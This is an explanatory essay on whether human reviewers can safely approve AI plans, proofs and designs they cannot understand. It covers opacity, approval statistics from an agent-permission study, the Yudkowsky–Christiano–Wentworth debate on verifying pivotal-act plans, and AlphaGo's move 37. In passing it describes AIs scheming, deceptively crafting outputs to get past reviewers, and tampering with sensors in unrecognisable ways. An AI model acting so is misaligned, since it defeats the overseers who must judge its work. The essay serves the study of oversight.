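# Human review of AI plans and designs that exceed reviewers' comprehension

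## What a reviewer does, and three ways an output can exceed understanding

In human review of AI outputs, a person examines what an AI system has produced and decides whether to approve it for use. The output may be a change to a program, a mathematical proof, a move in a game, a business plan or the design of a drug molecule. When people produced such work, a competent reviewer could usually follow it with enough effort. AI systems now produce work that the people approving it cannot fully follow, which raises the question of what a person can still judge about a plan or design without knowing why it should work.

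Review before use is one part of human oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when they see a risk, and they judge it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Their definition also covers watching a system while it runs and retraining it after a failure. Review before use is narrower, because the reviewer approves or rejects a single output before it takes effect. This is valuable where harm would be hard to undo, but difficult because the reviewer has to decide before seeing the consequences.

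Suppose an AI system writes a patch for a shop's payment program to stop it charging some customers twice. The patch is the output, and the reasons it should stop the double charges are its rationale. The outcome is what happens to customers' bills once the shop installs the patch. Before then, the reviewer has the output, possibly the rationale, and at best a sample of outcomes from tests. An output is opaque when the reviewer cannot follow its rationale with the knowledge and time available. Any written explanation from the system is a claim about the rationale. It can be false even if the patch works, and a broken patch can come with a persuasive explanation.

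### Grades of understanding

At the lowest level of understanding, a reviewer can follow each step, seeing for example that a line of a proof follows from the lines above it or that an instruction copies a certain number. At a higher level, the reviewer knows why the whole thing works. At a still higher level, the reviewer can predict what it will do in conditions its maker never tried. Full comprehension requires both knowing why it works and being able to make such predictions.

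In mathematics, someone can follow every step of a proof without knowing why it takes those steps. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, cites Henri Poincaré's remark that to understand a theory, a person must know the reasons for taking a route as well as that it is free of obstacles. Proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof against the axioms, now check for obstacles. In September 2026 OpenAI released a 166-page proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can develop a singularity in finite time, with 616,000 lines of code in the proof assistant Lean to certify it. When Gamburd wrote, there was no public report of anyone having read all 166 pages.

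A month earlier, in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) had warned of this, a verified proof of a major result that nobody understands well enough to explain. Tao treats correctness, readability and digestion by other mathematicians as separate achievements. Mathematicians seldom had to separate them before. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) gives a plausible reason, which is that somebody had to read a proof to confirm it and came to understand it along the way.

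These grades need not be reached in order, though. Gamburd reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster explained the main ideas of a related, machine-assisted proof to a colleague in half an hour on the telephone. A listener in that position can know why an argument should work without having checked any of it.

Prediction is probably the most important grade of understanding for someone worried about harm, because an output can behave well in the conditions its maker tested and badly elsewhere. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) try to make understanding something an auditor could examine. They start from the philosopher Catherine Elgin's definition of understanding as a commitment to a linked body of information that is grounded in fact and lets its holder draw nontrivial inferences.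 From this they derive five abilities that a person deciding whether to deploy an AI system should demonstrate: to reason through the safety argument, explain it, predict how it would hold up if circumstances changed, challenge it and revise it.

Barrett and colleagues do not expect one person to understand everything. A decision-maker may defer to someone else's understanding of a part, provided that the deference is visible and the grounds for it are recorded. The decision-maker also keeps a register of what they do not understand and notes whether the decision depends on each gap. If it does, the decision-maker needs to do more work, defer with justification, or make no decision. Other gaps are tolerable. Barrett and colleagues have devised tests for the five abilities but have not yet given them to anyone. Filling in the register requires a person to notice each gap and judge whether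 it matters. An opaque output makes both hard, and better tests will not remove that difficulty.

### Three sources of opacity

A reviewer may simply lack knowledge that the output relies on. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* imagines showing people of the 11th century a sketch of an air conditioner without running the machine or explaining it. They want a cool house, they can see every line of the drawing, and they still have no reason to think it a good answer. *Strong uncontainability* tells the same story about the 10th century and lists some of the missing facts, such as the relation between pressure and temperature and the ability of electricity to drive a compressor. Cleverness would not help the medieval reader much. (The example illustrates Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of strong cognitive uncontainability, which applies to an agent whose winning strategies we would not recognise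 as winning even if shown them beforehand.)

An output can also exceed understanding because of its size. An engineer can fail to understand a million-line program even if they know every fact it relies on and would find any single page easy. At five seconds a line, eight hours a day, reading it once takes about 174 working days, with no time to work out how distant parts affect each other. A team can share the reading, but then no member has followed the whole program. Gamburd distinguishes between unread and unreadable proofs. People can presumably still read the 166 pages on Navier–Stokes, but Gamburd expects machines before long to produce proofs too intricate for anyone to understand in a lifetime.

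Finally, an output can exceed understanding because nobody knows a short explanation of why it works. For example, a program might vary a molecule thousands of times and keep whichever version binds best to a target protein. The chosen molecule may have only a few dozen atoms, and the chemist reviewing it may know all the relevant chemistry. But the chemist can't explain why it works and similar molecules don't, except to say that it scored best. There may be a simple reason that no one has found, or the effect may be the sum of many small contributions, with no explanation shorter than the full calculation.

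These three problems call for different remedies. A few physics lessons would be enough for the medieval reader. Time, colleagues and good tools would help somewhat with the million lines. Understanding the molecule requires new research, which may fail. Asking the AI system to explain itself helps only where an explanation exists and is short enough to use. A real output can have all three problems at once. Secrecy can cause the same difficulties. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes that a model may be opaque merely because its owner restricts access to it, in which case the remedy is disclosure.

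### Opaque outputs and opaque models

Most philosophical writing on opacity concerns the machine rather than its output. The standard definition of opacity comes from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time exactly when the agent does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The process is essentially opaque if the agent's nature makes knowing them all impossible. Humphreys was describing computer simulations, whose calculations are too fast and too numerous for any person or group to retrace.

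The reference to an agent and a time works well for outputs too. An air conditioner is opaque to the medieval reader but obvious to a refrigeration engineer. Opacity also comes in degrees, as San Pedro García (2024) argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*. Alvarado (2021) objects in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that accounts in Humphreys's tradition trace opacity to some shortcoming in the agent, such as missing skill, when some opacity in simulations and machine learning has a different source. If the molecule really has no short rationale, its opacity likewise seems not to come from a shortcoming in the reviewer.

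But Humphreys's definition applies to the process that leads to an output, and either can be opaque when the other is not. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede 2022) describes mathematicians who suspected a link between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots. They trained a neural network to predict an algebraic quantity, the signature, from geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They then identified the three measurements that contributed most to its predictions and used them to frame a conjecture in ordinary mathematical terms. Nobody could say what rules the network had learned, but this did not matter for the mathematics, because the mathematicians justified the result by other means.

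The reverse also happens. The program that found the molecule might be fifty lines long and clear to any programmer. Neural networks are produced this way. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) observes that the training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts numbers to reduce error, is transparent, but the trained network is not.

A reviewer can sometimes judge an output without knowing how the model works inside, and in other cases even full knowledge of the model's internals would not be enough. Duede argues that reviewers can set the internals aside only if someone supports the result independently. When people treat the network's answer as the finding itself, their only evidence for it is the network's track record. That record is evidence about typical answers, and a reviewer may have good reason to fear that the one under review is not typical.

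### Two questions, and what approval adds

A reviewer has to check whether an output does its task and whether it does anything disastrous. The payment patch may stop the double charges but also erase the shop's records once a year. Severe harm like this that is hard to reverse is called a catastrophic side effect, whether or not the output achieves its aim. The task is one stated effect, so a tester knows roughly where to look, while a disaster could involve anything the output might touch, much of which nobody has listed. Checking the task is easier, but it can still go wrong. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) notes that a proof assistant will certify a flawless proof of a theorem subtly different from the intended one.

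A false acceptance is the approval of an output that is wrong or harmful. The EU's data protection supervisor warns that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes (EDPS, 2025), so a human approval step may not reduce false acceptances. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) call oversight effective when it reliably reduces risk, and some arithmetic shows what that requires.

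In a hypothetical set of 1,000 proposals, 20 (2%) are harmful. One reviewer rejects 60% of the harmful proposals and 10% of the harmless ones. Another rejects 10% of each.

| | Harmful, approved | Harmless, approved | Harmful share of approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Rejects 60% of harmful, 10% of harmless | 8 | 882 | about 0.9% |
| Rejects 10% of both | 18 | 882 | 2% |

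The second reviewer rejects 100 proposals and may look strict, but each approved proposal is still as likely to be harmful as it was before review. The odds that an approved proposal is harmful equal the odds before review multiplied by the share of harmful proposals the reviewer approves and divided by the share of harmless ones the reviewer approves. The ratio of these shares is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, for the first reviewer and 1 for the second. Signal detection theory, the framework that Langer, Baum and Schlicker apply, calls the ability to tell harmful proposals from harmless ones "sensitivity" and the general inclination to reject "response bias". A reviewer with no sensitivity has a ratio of 1, whatever their response bias.

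Even with the better reviewer, the remaining risk is worrying if the harms are catastrophic. Each proposal this reviewer approves has a 0.9% chance of being harmful, so the chance of at least one harmful proposal in 100 independent approvals is about 59%, compared with 87% without review.

Measured rates can be much worse than the invented ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. In a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) caught it. The detection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

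If we take the 3% that users reject as a rough rate for harmless commands, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones would bring the 2% in the example down to about 1.8%. At a 5% catch rate, it would stay at almost 2%. Engineers guarding their own code may well do better, since the testers were not working on their own projects and Anthropic published the figures to support replacing these requests with an automatic check. Users also reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely, though a high rejection rate does not show that they reject the right ones.

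The dangerous commands in that study were understandable. Gaube and colleagues divide monitoring into having the relevant information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. The testers had the information, but many probably failed to notice it. When an output is opaque, even an attentive reviewer who has all the information can fail to interpret it correctly.

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026), a position paper on delegating work to AI agents, is about the difference between approving an output and understanding it. If a rule requires a person only to approve or reject an output, they can comply without understanding it at all. Suppose an agent reports that it resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. That may be a true account or just an explanation that gets the reviewer to approve. If the agent adds that the older version still referred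 to a part of the system that no longer exists, the reviewer has something to check. Lumbroso defines a rubber stamp as "approval invariant to content", which includes a reviewer who rejects a tenth of outputs regardless of content as well as one who rejects nothing.

Lumbroso's remedy is to record, with every consequential choice, the condition that would have reversed it. Under the proposed test, someone who took no part in the work reads only this record and predicts whether a given change to the task would reverse the choice. The tester then has the same model start afresh from the original brief, once with the change and once without, and compares the results with the prediction. In the worked example, an agent picks a login scheme for a phone app and notes that it would choose differently if security staff needed to be able to cut off a user's access from the next request. A reader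 should predict that adding this requirement would change the choice and that changing the app's colour would not.

Lumbroso has not yet run the test on any case. An audit of ten reversal conditions written in actual use found that all ten described how hard the choice would be to reverse, when they should have named what would prompt a reversal. A record can also pass the test even if the choice is not a good one, since the test measures only whether the record predicts what the agent does.

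Still, a reviewer lowers the harmful share in the arithmetic by telling harmful proposals from harmless ones, and understanding them is only one way to do that. A reviewer who cannot follow patches, but has a test that most harmful ones fail, will tell them apart better than an expert who could follow them but has stopped reading. This advantage is limited to the kinds of harm the test can reveal.

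## Whether a plan beyond the reviewer's knowledge can be checked

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that people could not safely review the AI outputs that would matter most. He made the argument in 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied the same month that checking work is much easier than producing it in nearly every field. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, then disputed that general claim. The three disagree about how much a reviewer can learn from a plan before anyone carries it out.

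### Yudkowsky's argument

The argument concerns plans for a "pivotal act", Yudkowsky's term for an act large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's usual example is burning all the graphics processors on which AI systems run. It is meant as a rough gauge of the power needed, and Yudkowsky does not recommend it. Items 28 to 30 of the list run roughly as follows:

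1. A powerful AI searches options that people do not. They cannot go through all the possibilities it examines or foresee all the consequences of its outputs.
2. Those outputs take effect through the real world, which is huge and which people only partly understand. Inspecting an output therefore cannot tell them whether its consequences will be good.
3. If people cannot already carry out a pivotal act, a plan for one must use something that the AI has worked out and they don't know. Their own knowledge is then not enough to work out all the plan's results.
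4. So there is no plan for a pivotal act that people could make safe to use by checking it first.

Yudkowsky adds that if people fully understand an AI's plans in advance, the AI must be much weaker than people in that field. Nobody could claim to understand all the effects of a plan made by an equally capable person who was trying to fool them.

The argument does not demand certainty, so pointing out that engineers also manage without it does not answer the argument. The MIRI list explicitly makes no claim about what is impossible in principle, and Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AGI that had a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people.

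The first premise is true, and people can't retrace the AI's search, but a reviewer has only one plan to judge. A chemist, for example, can test a molecule without looking at the thousands that a program discarded. The size of the search explains why people could not have predicted the plan, but whether they can judge it depends on the other premises.

### Knowing who will win without knowing how

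People can know a good deal about an outcome without being able to predict the steps that lead to it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did. Its programmers had built a player stronger than themselves, so they couldn't predict its every move, but they still knew that it would try to win.

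Arbital then describes a second, hypothetical program, RandomBlue. At each turn an observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, perhaps 5% to each of twenty, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. The observer has the same expectations about the next move from either program, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. A surprising move is probably a blunder if it comes from RandomBlue, but probably better than the observer's best guess if it comes from Deep Blue.

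When a very capable system proposes a strange plan, the reviewer has some evidence that the plan will achieve the system's aim. This is reassuring only if the reviewer already knows that aim. Deep Blue's programmers knew its aim because they had written it into the program, and an ordinary chess move has no effects outside the game.

A good player can often see why a winning move works once it is on the board. Strong cognitive uncontainability is worse because reviewers can't see why a plan works even after they are shown it, as with the medieval reviewers of the air conditioner. Yudkowsky uses the air conditioner again in item 36 to argue that people should expect to lose to a superintelligence in any complicated domain they understand poorly, such as the human mind.

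Tic-tac-toe is at the other extreme, because a person can learn to play it so well that even a perfect opponent can only draw. Arbital points out that this holds only while the opponent has no options outside the game. A computer that could turn its circuits into a radio might get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch the human player. Uncontainability therefore depends on what the agent can affect as well as how clever it is.

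How much of the world resembles tic-tac-toe is debatable. *Strong uncontainability* notes that human psychology has often surprised people, and that we would have to be the first generation to know all the true laws of nature. But chemists know enough to be confident that no ordinary reagent will turn lead into gold, however clever the person using it. Such knowledge helps a reviewer because a known law limits what a plan can do, even if the reviewer can't understand the plan.

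The air-conditioner example also shows that switching the machine on, which most reviewers would do first, is not an adequate check. They would learn within minutes that it cooled the room, but not why it did or whether it was harmless. Many cooling machines used to contain chlorofluorocarbons, gases that chemists introduced as refrigerants around 1930. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Testing whether a machine cooled a room would not have revealed this, even to the engineers who designed the machines and understood why they worked.

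That history supports the second premise, that inspecting an output cannot establish that its consequences will be good. But it also supports the premise for human designs, which people approve all the time. They can do this partly because most mistakes are small enough to survive and correct. The premise is most worrying where people could not survive or correct a mistake.

### Christiano's reply

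In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano calls the claim that people couldn't check such plans probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because it fits badly with experience in research and development. When a commenter asked for five or ten examples, Christiano offered several:

- A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea that they could not have had.
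- Checking a program is easier than writing it, at least for someone who can use it, get clear explanations and ask for good tests.
- General relativity was much harder to invent than it is to confirm.
- It is far easier to tell whether a quantum computer works than to build one, if one can run experiments on it.

Christiano thinks the same is true of philosophy papers and ideas for making AI safe, though he grants that such fields have less objective evidence.

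In most of these examples, reviewers do more than read, since they also run the program, experiment on the machine or compare the theory with observations. Yudkowsky answers that checking is easy where people can try something and see whether it works, or where they already know what makes an answer good. Nobody can try out a pivotal act. The example closest to judging a plan before use is judging a computer chip from its design and manufacturing process. Christiano thinks this is almost certainly easier than producing the design, but says he has less first-hand experience of it.

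Christiano also denies that a pivotal act is necessary. AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as safety research and convincing demonstrations of what unsafe systems do. Reviewers could then judge each contribution separately and learn from earlier ones. He expects AI's speed and low cost to transform the world well before AI understands much that people do not.

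If that is right, the third premise has a gap. Yudkowsky says that the AI must know at least one new fact, that this series of actions leads to the result people want. That is true of any plan people had not thought of, but it does not follow that the AI knows laws or mechanisms the reviewers have never heard of, which is why the air conditioner is unrecognisable. People may have missed the plan only because nobody had time to find it. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires pivotal acts to rely on unknown laws or mechanisms, as the air conditioner does. They may well do so, but the argument does not establish it.

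Christiano accepts that such plans are possible. In a footnote to *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he grants that an AI might tamper with sensors by exploiting facts so unfamiliar that people could not recognise the tampering even after a very long examination, and that many bad actions have no recognisable consequences for years. He and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about how soon AI systems will produce such plans, and how much people can get done with AI before then.

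### What the comparison with NP supports

Part of the intuition that checking an answer is easier than finding one comes from computer science. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class P if a computer can solve it in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. As *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* explains, a problem belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate, which is extra information that lets a computer confirm the answer within the same kind of time limit.

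Suppose a school has to fit 300 exams into ten time slots without giving any pupil two at once. There are 10³⁰⁰ ways to assign the exams, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every problem of this kind. But anyone can check a finished timetable for clashes by going through the pupils one by one. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that checking is easier than solving for some problems.

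*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* warns of two problems with using an untrusted AI to answer questions where a "yes" can be proved by a certificate that the user checks. First, if no valid certificate arrives, the user cannot tell whether the true answer is "no" or the AI failed or refused to provide a certificate. Second, it is unsafe for people to look at the certificate, because there may be many valid ones and the AI chooses among them. For example, an exam timetable could pass a check for clashes and still give one pupil six exams in a row.

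Wentworth objects in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that NP is a biased sample because it contains, by definition, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. The intuition therefore supports only the claim that checking is easier than producing among problems where checking is easy. Wentworth's counterexample is programs that halt, or eventually stop running. Such programs are easy to write, but no procedure can tell for every program whether it halts. A commenter suggests a simpler case. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but someone given only the product may find it very hard to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors.

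The reviewer could ask for the two primes, though, and then the check would be quick. Another commenter makes the same point about halting, saying the reviewer can demand a proof along with the program and reject any proof that is too hard to follow. So Wentworth's example shows that people can produce things others can't check, but not that someone who wants a halting program has to accept one they can't check.

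### Showing that a plan works and that it does no harm

In the exam problem, a single timetable proves that the answer is yes. The question whether a plan achieves its aim can be like this, because one feature that does the job is enough. Write W(x) for "feature x achieves the aim" and H(x) for "feature x does severe harm", where a feature may be a combination of parts. The reviewer wants to establish two things:

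- ∃x W(x): some feature achieves the aim.
- ∀x ¬H(x): no feature does severe harm.

One example proves that a plan works, but no single example can prove that it is harmless.

A commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* says that whether a plan is free of a hidden, world-ending message is more like a problem in co-NP, the class in which "no" answers have short proofs that are easy to check. Anyone who finds such a message can prove that the plan is unsafe, but the absence of one is not easy to confirm from the plan alone. The commenter thinks that deciding whether some actions are the first half of a strategy to take over the world may be more like a problem in PSPACE, a class that includes working out who wins certain games. The reviewer would then have to consider every possible reply to every later move.

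Security flaws in software show the same asymmetry. Christiano says it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a flaw but quite easy to confirm a correct report of one, so he hopes AI systems will find flaws for people to confirm. One commenter worried that even if people fixed every flaw the AI reported, the reports might stop while flaws remained.

A proof can rule out a harm completely, as long as someone can state the harm exactly. *Provably safe systems* (2023) notes that people can validate such proofs even if the AI that wrote them is misaligned, meaning that it doesn't have the goals its makers intended. Yudkowsky replies that anyone who could state the right theorem would already have solved nearly the whole problem.

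### "Easier" and "easy"

Wentworth's later essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), uses consumer goods as evidence. Wentworth expects that a close study of almost any household object would reveal flaws that the buyer had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. For example, a desk and screen may hold someone's neck at an awkward angle, so that it aches hours later for no obvious reason. Since buyers don't know what to look for, manufacturers have little incentive to fix these flaws.

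Outsourced code has similar problems. If a contractor sends back a large piece of C code, the customer wants to know that it does what they want and has no security holes. Formal verification tools can prove both in principle, but Wentworth says that in practice, describing what the customer wants in the tool's language takes at least as much work as writing the program.

Choosing the best fridge is not a problem in the sense of complexity theory, as a commenter rightly objects to Wentworth, who calls it a problem outside NP. The comparison with NP would require a specification, an exact statement of the properties the fridge must have. Nobody can write one that tests which fridge best serves a person's long-term values, so even unlimited computing power would not help.

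Another commenter objects that the essay attacks the wrong claim, since Christiano claims that checking is easier than producing, while Wentworth's examples are about whether checking is easy. Hidden faults in a fridge would count against Christiano's claim only if building a better fridge were easier than noticing them. Other commenters note that buyers can tell whether a bottle is watertight or a grinder grinds pepper without being able to make either.

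A plan can be much easier to check than to write and still take more time to check than the reviewer has. For example, if a plan takes 10,000 hours to write and 1,000 hours to check, a reviewer with 40 hours can't check it.

How well a reviewer must be able to check a plan depends on the alternative to using it. Someone who needs a fridge will be better off with a flawed one than with one they built themselves, so it is enough that checking a fridge is easier than building one. A reviewer deciding whether to release a plan that might kill millions can often leave things as they are, so they need to know whether the plan is safe, however hard it would have been to write.

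Wentworth argues that people cannot delegate safety work to AI if survival depends on even one property that is hard to check. Such properties might include whether a system is strategically deceptive and whether it will build another AI. A critic accuses Wentworth of defending the modest claim that some properties are hard to check while relying on the bold claim that most important ones are. When the harm is catastrophic, though, the argument needs little more than the modest claim, because easy checks on other properties are not enough if safety also depends on one that nobody can check.

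### Rejecting whatever the reviewer cannot confirm

Christiano proposes that reviewers reject plans that are too hard to check. Suppose a customer asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take a very precise instrument, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt. This policy requires nearly every approved plan to be good, but it allows the reviewer to reject many good plans too.

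Reviewers can avoid harm from outputs that baffle them, such as programs they can't tell will halt, by rejecting them. Medieval householders who reject an air conditioner because they don't understand it stay hot but come to no harm. Rejecting baffling outputs doesn't protect reviewers from bad plans that seem clear. One commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* distinguishes outputs that leave a reviewer unsure from outputs that the reviewer confidently misjudges, and expects a good reviewer to make few such misjudgements. Even experts make some. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published, in good faith, a flawed proof that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

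Wentworth is worried about a producer looking for outputs that will get past the reviewer. Sending back a rejected draft gives such a producer another attempt. If each harmful draft has an independent 1% chance of seeming obviously safe, and the producer submits a new one after every rejection, the chance that at least one of the first hundred gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A reviewer can reduce this risk by treating repeated rejections as evidence against the producer, or by stopping after a few.

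Christiano says that delegation needs only a "meaningful probability" of catching fraud. That may be enough to deter a contractor who expects to work again, but it is not enough when wrongly accepting a single plan could be catastrophic.

### Learning the missing facts, or keeping to familiar plans

A reviewer who doesn't understand a plan could try to learn the facts they are missing instead of rejecting it. If a medieval reader were baffled by a drawing of an air conditioner, a teacher could use a simple pump to show that air heats up when compressed. The reader could test each of the other missing facts separately, and the drawing would start to make sense. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether some useful knowledge is entirely beyond human understanding, as an air conditioner is beyond a chimpanzee's.

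Teaching reviewers why a plan works may still leave out the facts that would reveal its harm. A complete course on refrigeration in 1950 would not have mentioned the ozone layer, because nobody knew that some refrigerants could damage it. If the AI that wrote the plan does the teaching, it also chooses what to leave out.

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, gives a harder example in *How could we know that an AGI system will have good consequences?* (2022). An AI's plan is an enormous string of bits. Reviewers decode it and find instructions for making DNA. The DNA supposedly codes for a protein factory, which people could use to build a general-purpose molecular-scale factory. With enough study, the reviewers might satisfy themselves that the DNA would do this, but it would be much harder to confirm that this is "all and only" what the plan does.

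Soares also points out that a real plan is more like a tree than a story. The AI might propose to build a laboratory, run experiments and use the results to design the protein factory. Nobody can teach the reviewers the facts they need to judge the later steps until the experiments have been run. They could approve one experiment at a time, which would be slow but let them learn as they went. If they approve the whole plan at the start, they are trusting the AI's judgement and goals, and reading the plan gives them little evidence about either.

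A reviewer could instead accept only plans of a familiar kind. Many websites do something similar with text from their users. It is hard to confirm that an arbitrary piece of HTML, the language of web pages, is harmless, so these sites accept only a much simpler formatting language. Their engineers can check that none of its features does harm, because there are few features and they know them all. A commenter on Soares's argument thinks that people could probably identify some classes of pivotal act about which an AI could not easily fool them, but warns that people would feel just as confident about other classes and be wrong.

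Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* discusses an AI that may only prove theorems chosen in advance, with a checker that reports success or failure. It advises anyone who proposes such a restriction to say exactly how they would use the AI to save the world, because the attempt often reveals that the idea is either not very safe or not very useful. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* is more optimistic, suggesting that an AI limited to confirming "yes" answers to NP problems could be quite powerful. Either way, people who keep to familiar plans give up anything that only an unfamiliar plan could achieve.

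### What each side would count as evidence

Christiano asked Wentworth for a program with a flaw that is still hard to recognise after someone has pointed it out. Software is a good place to look because whoever reports a flaw can show that it is real by attacking the program, even if the reviewer can't follow the report. Christiano had looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them. Flaws that took a hundred hours or great expertise to confirm would count against Christiano's view.

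Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such flaws even if they were common, so it means little that nobody has produced one. Wentworth took the notorious unreliability of juries as indirect evidence that ordinary people can't always follow a lawyer who correctly points out a flaw in the other side's case. Another commenter thought it more likely that juries misunderstand or ignore the official criteria. Christiano answered that people can still try to construct hard examples and see how long others take to confirm them. Such experiments would be worth doing, but they would measure how well people recognise flaws that someone has already found, and undiscovered flaws are a bigger risk when reviewing an opaque plan.

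Wentworth thinks the claim about household goods can be tested, but that doing so would require researching many objects in depth. Yudkowsky cites the field of AI safety, where he and Christiano have argued for years and onlookers can't work out who is right. This is decent evidence that checking is hard in at least one field that matters to both of them.

Christiano and Wentworth often mixed up honest and dishonest producers in their argument. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) treats them separately, discussing failures of evaluation first and then adding the possibility of scheming, in which an AI deliberately deceives people. Wentworth's fridge example doesn't depend on deliberate deception, since an honest manufacturer can make a product whose faults buyers don't notice. Sending work back is a good policy when an AI is honest and can do better, but it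 is riskier when the AI is scheming.

By 2026 there was stronger evidence on both sides. The machine-checked Navier–Stokes proof settled a question that mathematicians had failed to settle. This refutes a broad reading of Yudkowsky's argument, that people cannot check anything they could not have produced. It does not refute the claim about pivotal acts, because the correctness of a proof does not depend on events in the outside world, as the success of a pivotal act does.

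However, most testers in Anthropic's study of command approvals missed the dangerous command, which nobody had pointed out to them. If someone had, they could probably have confirmed the danger easily, as Christiano would predict.

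## Judging game moves and machine-checked proofs without following them

People have relied for decades on chess programs that play better than they do, and mathematicians now accept proofs that nobody has read in full. Games and formal mathematics have exact rules for success, so a reviewer can sometimes establish that an output is right without following the reasoning behind it. Often, though, the evidence is about the program that produced the output and only indirectly about the output.

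### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played five games against Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 world titles, and won four. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing one, further from the edge than people normally do. DeepMind's chief executive recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. A viewer in the online discussion *what was so great about move 37* remembers Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional, putting the stone on the demonstration board and then moving it, as if someone had relayed the move wrongly. According to Google Arts & Culture, AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would choose it.

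The commentators could name the type of move, say that it went against convention and work out the likely replies, but they could not say whether it was good. The American Go E-Journal reported that later in the game they couldn't even tell who was ahead, although AlphaGo had rated itself the likelier winner since the midway point.

AlphaGo won the game. Hassabis calls the move decisive and says that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place. The win is weak evidence that the move was good, because AlphaGo played more than a hundred moves in that game and the result does not show which of them contributed to it. A strong player can also win despite a bad move.

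Stronger programs later provided better evidence. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), the open-source program KataGo makes one exchange of moves first and then plays the same move 37. KataGo's main developer, David Wu, gives a cooler verdict than Hassabis in *what was so great about move 37*. The move was good, but others were about equally good, and modern programs' evaluation of the position hardly changes when AlphaGo plays it. So the move was probably sound, but the game did not turn on it. (KataGo also learned by playing against itself, so its agreement with AlphaGo is not fully independent.)

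Wu doubts that anyone could usefully explain the move in words. The continuations are fairly simple, but it is hard to judge whether the positions they lead to will be good over the next 50 to 100 moves, and players develop that judgement by practice. In an interview with Lantz in *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse makes a similar point about a 2026 match in which the world's top player, Shin Jinseo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start. Morse thinks Shin calculated better than the program, but might foresee three quite different ways to win, by 9, 8 or 7 points, and be unable to tell which one gave which margin. A reviewer can therefore follow every line of play after a Go move and still have no way to arrive at the program's evaluation of it.

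A move's strangeness is poor evidence of whether it is good or bad. In the fourth game, Lee played a surprising move, the 78th, and AlphaGo answered badly. AlphaGo still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and its estimate fell only several moves later. It then played a series of odd moves that were mistakes. Anyone who had learned from move 37 to trust AlphaGo's odd moves would have trusted these too.

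Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, points out that grandmasters could have graded a chess program's moves in 1970, but by the late 1990s the moves they preferred were not always the ones that won. People now rank chess programs by having them play each other. This outcome-only review works because every game has a clear result. Manheim contrasts it with a medical system that detects a cancer no doctor can see. Doctors would mark the diagnosis as an error, and would learn otherwise only if someone checked on the patient a year later.

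### Moves that are certainly correct

Near the end of a chess game, a reviewer can have certainty about each move. An endgame tablebase is a complete list of positions with a small number of pieces, giving the result of each under perfect play. Programmers build it backwards:

1. The program lists every legal position with the chosen pieces and marks those that are checkmate.
2. It marks a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
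3. It marks a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it can mark nothing more. The remaining positions are draws.

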